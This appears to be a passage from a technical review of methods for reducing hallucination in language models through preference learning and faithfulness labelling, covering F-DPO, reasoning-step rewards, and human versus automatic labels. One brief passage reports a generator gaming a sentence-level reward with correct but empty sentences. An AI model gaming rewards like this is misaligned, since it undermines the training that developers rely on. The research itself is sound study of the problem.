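Many developers already have preference pairs that people or models labelled for general quality. Some of these pairs favour a confident false answer over a plain correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a correction called F-DPO. A judge labels each answer factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

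L = −log σ(β(g − g₀ − λd))

Here d is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, and 0 if both answers have the same label, in which case the pair trains as in ordinary DPO. λ is now the size of the margin, which Chaduvula and colleagues set to 100, and the other symbols are the same as in the ordinary DPO loss. With β = 0.1, this margin doubles the initial gradient on pairs that differ in factuality, and the gradient hardly weakens until the log-probability gap has widened by nearly 100.

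They applied this to 45,000 pairs, some of which contained answers with deliberately inserted errors. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and scored the trained models. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, first on held-out questions from the same data and then on AlpacaEval, a separate set of general instructions.

| Model | Same data: before | Same data: DPO | Same data: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
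|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ordinary DPO on general preferences made five of the seven models less factual, according to this judge. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, though it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training. But the large gains appear only on questions from the same data. On AlpacaEval, no model changed by more than two points, and Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the original data, got slightly worse.

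The judge is a weak point because it labelled the answers without looking up any evidence. It was also instructed to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption, and 9 to a refusal, with the explanation that the first answer promoted illegal and unethical actions. The models may therefore have learned, in part, to refuse such requests. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's scores and human ratings on a sample of answers, but that does not show which property both sets of scores measure.

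Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On its multiple-choice version, which needs no judge, F-DPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

Swapping the labels reduced hallucination less than adding the margin did. On Qwen3-8B, swapping alone lowered the hallucination rate from ordinary DPO's 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%, and the two together lowered it to 8.4%. The formula suggests that the margin works even without swapping because it strengthens correctly ordered pairs and effectively discards wrongly ordered ones. In a wrongly ordered pair, d is −1, so the margin makes the loss almost zero and the pair has practically no influence.

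### When the rejected answer is also right

A pair can also mislead when both answers are correct. Suppose the question is how the council voted on the flood wall. The preferred answer, written in advance, is "7 to 4". The rejected one, from the generator, is "The council approved the wall by 7 votes to 4." DPO would make the generator's correct answer less probable and teach the generator only to be brief.

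In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) found that the rejected answer can be factually right in most of a dataset's preference pairs. They first trained a model on documents containing new facts, then used DPO to help it recall those facts without the documents. In each pair, the preferred answer was the correct one supplied with the question, and the rejected answer was the model's own. A language-model judge scored each rejected answer from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with the preferred answer or, for questions about long stories, for accuracy against the story. About two-thirds of the rejected answers about stories were factually right, as were 85% of those about facts that had changed over time.

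Their method keeps the usual direction for pairs whose rejected answer is wrong (a score below 0.5) and reverses it for the others. If p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets a weight of

w = p / (1 − p)

For the changing facts, p was 0.148, so w was 0.174. Out of 1,000 pairs, 148 push the model towards both the facts and the style of the supplied answers. The other 852 push it away from that style, with a total weight of 852 × 0.174 = 148. These effects on style cancel, leaving the factual differences in the 148 pairs. This holds on average at the start of training, provided the difference in style is about the same in every pair.

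| Questions about | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories, multiple choice | 56.2% | 56.5% | 59.2% |
| Facts that changed over time | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |

On changing facts, ordinary DPO made the model lose some of what it could already recall. This result comes from a single training run, and gpt-5-mini both scored the pairs and graded the answers, but Yamamoto and Kawahara saw the same pattern with two other base models. The gain on stories is less certain, although measuring it needs no judge. The table shows the best saved copy from each method, and over three runs the new method's best copies averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points.

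Dropping the pairs whose rejected answer was correct worked less well than reversing them. Accuracy on the stories after dropping them was 55.8%, slightly below the starting accuracy, because the remaining pairs still favoured the style of the supplied answers. The filters described earlier have the same problem whenever the preferred answers all come from a different writer.

Neither F-DPO nor style-debiased DPO searches for evidence. A developer could base either correction on a claim-checking judge's verdicts, but the judge's search errors would then affect the correction. Reversing a pair because of a wrong verdict does more harm than dropping it.

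### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Many current generators write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't automatically make them more factual. In tests by Chen and colleagues, 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had support, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small reasoning models that answer questions from supplied passages, so their judges could check faithfulness directly. In one experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Its answers to questions about news articles became more faithful (74.3%, up from 67.4%), but its reasoning became less faithful. Even before training, only 6% of its reasoning texts were free of unsupported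 sentences. Rewarding the final answer reinforces all the reasoning before it, including any misreading that did not make the answer wrong.

Nie and colleagues' own method also scores each sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If it is right, a small classifier gives each sentence 1 or −1, depending on whether the passage supports it. The generator soon learned to exploit this scoring with sentences that were correct but added nothing, so the researchers introduced a penalty for repeating earlier content.

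They also used the classifier to create comparisons. They cut off the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and had the generator continue again from there. The two versions differ only from the error onwards, so any difference in reward applies to the part that needs correcting.

The table shows averages over five question sets. A language model judged whether answers were faithful. Accuracy measures word overlap with the correct answer.

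| Reward | DeepSeek 1.5B: faithful | DeepSeek 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen3 1.7B: faithful | Qwen3 1.7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Reasoning and answer | 79.8% | 62.3 | 91.5% | 73.7 |

Rewarding only the final answer left Qwen3's accuracy almost unchanged but made its answers much less faithful. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret because accuracy fell even though the reward was for correct answers, which suggests that this training run did not work well.

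With the sentence scores but without the restarted reasoning, the DeepSeek model's answers were only 67.2% faithful, hardly better than before training and well below the result of rewarding the final answer alone. Most of the benefit for answers therefore seems to come from comparing two continuations of the same text, which is similar to training on near-identical preference pairs.

Rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing, as Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, point out, because a lucky guess earns a reward and "I don't know" earns nothing. Their reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it answered correctly at a rate x and wrongly at a rate y, a correct answer now earns y, a wrong one costs x, and declining to answer earns 0. A model with a probability c of being right gains by answering only if

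cy − (1 − c)x > 0, which means c > x / (x + y)

A model that was right on 60% of questions, wrong on 30% and declined the rest should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above two-thirds, which is its original accuracy on the questions it attempted. Combined with a check that each reasoning step uses the required evidence, this reward reduced wrong answers by 4.7 percentage points and increased correct ones by 1.6 points compared with earlier methods of the same kind.

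### What developers report about their graders

Developers of large commercial models also use claim-checking judges, at least for evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader, a language model with web access, that looks for factual errors in responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be correct in identifying errors that people had missed.

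The 75% agreement is hard to correct for chance without knowing how many of the sampled claims were wrong. If the grader and the people had each marked a random 10% of claims as wrong, they would have agreed on 82% of all claims. OpenAI's interpretation of the disagreements is plausible, since reviewers in the benchmark study by Atasoy and colleagues also often sided with the models.

For two public sets of factual questions, OpenAI instead had its o3 model list the relevant claims in each response, then check them online in batches of ten and mark each one true, false or unsure. The card does not report how often this grader agreed with humans.

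OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the same card, shows the trade-off between precision and detail in released models:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

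On average, gpt-5-thinking produced half a correct claim fewer per response than o3, but it also reduced wrong claims from roughly 1.1 to 0.3 per response. Most readers would accept that tradeoff. The case for gpt-5-main over GPT-4o is weaker, because it produced nearly one fewer correct claim per response and only about 0.4 fewer wrong ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. These cases come from real use, but users tend to flag errors they can recognise, so convincing false claims are less likely to be included.

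Researchers outside the large developers often report higher agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of claims and with another, who labelled a different set of claims, on 95.0%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the claims they both labelled. *LLMpedia* reports 88% to 94% agreement between experts and its judge for "supported" and "lacking evidence" verdicts. But the experts saw the judge's verdict and the same search results, so their agreement doesn't show whether the search missed anything.

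*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of how models use search results, has the most cautious procedure. Simple rules check whatever they can, such as whether a quotation appears word for word on the cited page. A language model grades the rest, but only on types of question where it has matched human labels at least 90% of the time. A person reads every citation that appears unfaithful before it counts as an error, and a failure to find something on a page never counts as one automatically.

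That much human checking is too expensive for thousands of training pairs, but a developer can have people check a sample of about 100 claims that the judge marked unsupported. The checkers search for their own evidence and record whether each mistake came from splitting the answer into claims, searching or reading the evidence. If 20 of the claims are true and the search caused 15 of those mistakes, a better search tool will improve the ranking more than a better language model will.

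## Automatic labels compared with human labels

If people can check only a few hundred items, most projects should let an automatic judge label the training pairs and have people define the question, test the judge and read the trained generator's output. The evidence for this division of work is strong on cost and fairly good on overall quality, but few experiments have compared human and automatic labels on faithfulness.

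### The case for automatic labels

Detailed human labels are expensive. Song and colleagues put the cost of labeling 2,025 summaries at more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) collected those labels for *UniSumEval*, a benchmark of summaries by nine models. Three people checked each of 8,133 summary sentences for errors. The cost also covered comparing summary sentences with key facts, in about 101,000 combinations, so faithfulness labels alone would have cost less.

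A simple preference label is cheaper. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated that it cost $0.67 for a crowd worker to read a Reddit post and compare two summaries, and $0.06 for GPT-4 to compare them in both orders at 2023 prices. The difference is now much larger, since scoring both summaries with FaithLens costs about a sixtieth of a cent at the price given earlier.

Having more labels can make up for random errors. A label with a random error rate of ε carries roughly (1 − 2ε)² as much information about a preference as a perfect label. For a judge that is right on 75% of pairs, this is 0.25, so four of its labels carry about as much information as one perfect label. At the 2023 prices, $0.67 would buy eleven of the judge's labels.

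Judges are also faster. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a typical small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks. A judge can label a new batch of the generator's outputs within hours.

Finally, a developer can restrict an automatic judge to one question. An entailment model, for example, checks only whether the source supports the summary, so it needs no instructions to ignore how useful or enjoyable the summary is.

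### The case for human labels

People have to define what counts as faithful. For example, they must decide whether "a large majority" fairly describes a 7–4 vote, and whether a true but unsupported detail is an error. Without human-labelled examples, a developer cannot measure an automatic judge's accuracy.

People can also find errors that every available judge misses. The *UniSumEval* annotators saw a language model's label for each sentence before giving their own. They rejected 19.31% of the errors it had flagged and found errors in 2.59% of the sentences it had accepted. Suppose the same rates hold for 50,000 sentences, of which the model flags 5,000. About 970 of the flagged sentences would be faithful, and about 1,170 of the accepted ones would contain an error. In total, about 5,200 sentences would contain errors, which is close to the model's count, but the model would have missed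 22% of them. A developer can therefore use a small human sample to correct an average, but not to find out which of the remaining labels are wrong.

These rates may understate the model's mistakes, because its verdicts probably influenced the annotators. Agreement among annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.28 when they saw only highlighted passages from the source, 0.55 when they also saw the verdict, and 0.63 when they saw the model's reasoning as well. The rise could come partly from better information and partly from deference to the model. *UniSumEval* used test items with known answers to catch people who accepted every verdict.

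One person's label is not enough. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human comparisons, used three to five annotators for each item and kept the three labels that agreed best. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 annotators in another dataset. It rated most of them as reliable but gave much less weight to a sizeable minority.

### A direct comparison on Reddit summaries

Lee and colleagues compared human and automatic labels in otherwise similar training runs. Both runs started from a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, that had learned by imitation to summarise Reddit posts. One run used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with existing human comparisons of summaries. The other used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with the largest PaLM 2 model comparing the same summaries. The researchers gave this model each pair in both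 orders and had it write an explanation before each verdict.

A separate reward model was then trained on each set of labels to predict preferences and supply the scores for reinforcement learning. People ranked the resulting summaries without ties. The adjusted figures estimate what the result would have been if the summaries had been the same length.

| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
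|---|---|---|
| AI labels against imitation only | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels against imitation only | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |

For overall quality, the AI labels worked about as well as the human ones. They agreed with human labels on 78.0% of pairs, while people are thought to agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in that dataset. The comparison favors the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

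Small differences in agreement with human labels may matter. A simpler prompt lowered agreement from 78.0% to 76.1%, and people preferred summaries from the model trained with the higher-agreement prompt 59% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on that prompt's labels was less accurate on held-out human preferences (74.2% against 77.9%). With only two runs, it is hard to say whether label agreement or reward model accuracy predicts summary quality.

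The results on faithfulness are inconclusive. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented details, such as a writer's age, where the RLAIF model did not. But when people ranked the two models' summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant. In one example that seems to favour RLHF, the writer of the post had bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor elsewhere for about 2,000. The RLHF summary reports both prices, but the RLAIF summary puts the price of the computer at 7,000.

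Training on both AI and human labels did no better than training on human labels alone. The model trained on both beat the imitation model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the one trained only on human labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest other combinations, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved model's outputs.

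### Human preferences in likelihood calibration

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, calibrated likelihoods using 64,000 human comparisons of the same kind. They first trained directly on the human-labelled pairs with the pairwise margin loss, using an imitation term as the anchor. The summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. The researchers suspected this was because other models had written the summaries in the pairs.

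Their main method instead used the 64,000 human labels to train a judge, an 11-billion-parameter model that predicted which of two summaries people preferred. It was right on 73.2% of held-out pairs. The 770-million-parameter generator wrote eight summaries of each post, and the judge compared them in a knockout tournament, which gave seven labeled pairs per post. The 117,000 training posts therefore produced roughly 820,000 automatic labels. So the generator learned from automatic labels here too, although the judge that produced them was trained on human preferences.

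Three crowd workers then judged summaries of 100 posts from four sources. "Extra imitation" means further imitation training on the summaries the judge ranked highest.

| | Reference | Imitation | Extra imitation | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen as best | 13% | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Average quality out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.10 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Rated factual | 94.16% | 94.85% | 94.85% | 96.56% |

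The gain in quality is large, but the gain in factuality could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 291 ratings, in which case SLiC-HF received only five more "factual" ratings than the imitation model. There is also no sign that factuality fell, even though SLiC-HF's summaries were about 60% longer and so had more room for errors. However, these ratings are only as reliable as the crowd workers' ability to notice errors.

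### Confident wording hides errors

As a rule of thumb, a chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as the reverse. Low human bias is doubtful for faithfulness, because *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers missed more errors in assertive text.

Researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in each text. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were.

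Crowd workers underreported factual errors and inconsistencies with the input, which faithfulness labels are meant to catch. They underreported more when the text was assertive and less when it was cautious. The researchers judged cautious answers less likely than ordinary ones to contain factual errors, but crowd workers thought they contained more. Complex language did not noticeably change how many factual errors crowd workers reported. The experiment did not vary fluency on its own, so it does not show whether fluent writing has the same effect as assertive writing.

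The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what the study was testing. But their results suggest a serious problem for training. If annotators overlook errors in confident summaries, a generator trained on their labels could learn to sound more confident instead of more faithful. Hosking and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Llama 2, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a rival model at the same level of rated quality. The two models differed in other ways too, so RLHF may not be the cause.

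Asking annotators a narrow question helps only partly. In another test, some annotators saw a response next to one that answered a different request. They marked the mismatched response as less factual, though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression had apparently affected their judgement of the facts. The paper recommends precise instructions, examples and a trained group of annotators. Having annotators mark each unsupported statement should also help, because they must then point to an error instead of reporting an impression.

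### Why overall preference is a poor substitute

Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each type of error affected overall quality scores. One group of crowd workers rated 900 outputs for quality, and another marked ten types of error in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the scores most, and much more than factual errors or inconsistencies with the input did.

The flood-wall candidates show how this affects a preference label. A reader who wants an informative summary may prefer C, which gives the cost but gets the vote count wrong, to A, which says only that the council approved a wall. That is a reasonable overall preference, even if the reader has noticed the error, but it is wrong as a faithfulness label.

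Suppose exactly one summary in each pair contains an error. Readers choose the faithful one because of the error in 30% of pairs. In the other 70%, they choose on other grounds, such as detail or style, and pick the faithful summary half the time. The overall preference then matches faithfulness on

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65% of pairs

If the unfaithful summary tends to be more detailed, and annotators prefer it in 60% of the decisions they don't base on faithfulness, the match between their preferences and faithfulness falls to 58%. Adding annotators would make the preference labels more consistent, but would not make them better labels of faithfulness.

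The same problem affects automatic labels. Lee and colleagues' prompt, for example, asked about coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality together. Song and colleagues found that detailed labels improved faithfulness far more than single quality scores did, and Ye and colleagues found lower faithfulness scores after training on human preferences. The question given to the labeller can therefore matter more than whether the labeller is a person or a model.

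### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Recent methods let a model label most pairs and use people for the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. A label is probably right if the reward model also scores the labelled winner much higher, and suspect if the scores are close or favour the loser. The method automatically reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and sends the next most suspect pairs to people. It then retrains the reward model, counting each human label several times and leaving out many of the remaining doubtful pairs.

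On Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy on held-out human preferences from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave about a fifth of that gain. Repeating the process without human labels barely improved accuracy. Xu and colleagues then trained a summariser with DPO on each set of labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each summariser's summaries with those of an imitation-trained model.

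| Labels used for training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 7% random human labels | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 7% targeted human labels | 62.3% |
| Human only | 60.2% |

The differences in win rate are small. The human labels were existing judgements of overall quality, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for faithfulness. The 88.0% accuracy is surprisingly high, since the reward model that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels reached only 79.3% on Reddit summaries. Xu and colleagues may have used pairs that were easier to predict.

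Systematic errors are a more serious problem. Suppose GPT-4o consistently ranks copied text higher. A reward model trained on its labels will learn that preference, so the wrong labels will look normal and the correct exceptions will look suspicious. People may then never see the pairs that most need correcting. Xu and colleagues have people check a random sample of the labels that look safe, but it makes up less than 0.1% of the data. A developer worried about faithfulness should make this sample much larger.

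Another approach uses disagreement between models to decide how many people should label each pair. *CropReward* (2026), a dataset for choosing how to crop photographs, had five models vote on each of 106,995 pairs. Two people labelled a pair if the vote was unanimous, four if one or two models dissented from a clear winner, and six if the vote was closely split. People supplied every final label without seeing the votes. This avoids relying on the models even when they are unanimous, but it is too expensive for most summarisation projects.

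Difficult pairs are often difficult for people too. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures, a judge agreed with people on 87.0% of pairs with large score gaps but only 46.7% of those with the smallest gaps. Two people labelling the same pair agreed 59.1% of the time, though this figure may count ties that the judge's figures leave out. A single human label on a close pair may therefore add little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) made the opposite choice from Xu and colleagues, with annotators starting from pairs that had a fairly objective answer and discarding those they could not decide.

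Human labels of faithfulness are most useful for pairs of summaries where judges disagree about something that can be checked against the source, such as a number or a cause. If the source fully supports both summaries, more human labels will only measure differences in taste.

### A budget with 500 human labels

Suppose a developer has 50,000 pairs of news summaries, one pair per article, and can afford human labels for 500. The example makes these assumptions:

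- FaithLens labels every pair, at the price given earlier.
- A trained annotator takes six minutes per pair and costs $30 an hour.
- Three annotators label each pair, and their majority vote is always right.
- In 40,000 ordinary pairs, the judge is right 85% of the time.
- In the other 10,000, one summary copies much more than the other, and the judge is right only 40% of the time.

The automatic labels cost about $8. Human labels cost $9 each, so 500 cost $4,500 and 50,000 would cost $450,000. The judge's overall accuracy is 76%. The value of the human labels depends heavily on how the developer uses them.

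| Use of the 500 human labels | Pairs for training | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 38,000 | 12,000 | 76.0% |
| Replace 500 random labels | 50,000 | 38,120 | 11,880 | 76.2% |
| Replace 500 labels that are no better than guesses | 50,000 | 38,250 | 11,750 | 76.5% |
| Test the judge on both groups and drop the worse one | 40,000 | 34,000 | 6,000 | 85.0% |
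| Train on the human labels alone | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100.0% |

Correcting individual labels hardly changes the total. Testing the judge removes 6,000 wrong labels, along with 4,000 correct ones. The table leaves out the few labels that the test itself corrects. The developer could then replace the dropped pairs with new ones in which both summaries copy about the same amount.

The test works only if it includes enough pairs from the smaller group. With 250 human labels from each group, the judge's estimated accuracy on the copying pairs is 40%, give or take 6 points, which is clearly below half. A random sample of 500 would include only about 100 copying pairs, so the margin of error would be almost 10 points. The developer should choose a few groups in advance, such as pairs that differ in copying or length, because if it checked dozens of groups, some would show low accuracy by chance.

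The final human evaluation, on 200 further articles, would add about $1,800 if each article also took three annotators six minutes. Each label would cost much more in medicine or law, where Lee and colleagues recommend trained experts, but the developer could divide the work in the same way.

If the remaining errors are random, the 40,000 automatic labels carry about as much information as 19,600 perfect ones (40,000 × 0.7²). The 500 human labels alone would be the better training set only if the judge were barely better than guessing. At an accuracy of 55% on every kind of pair, all 50,000 automatic labels would carry about as much information as 500 perfect ones.
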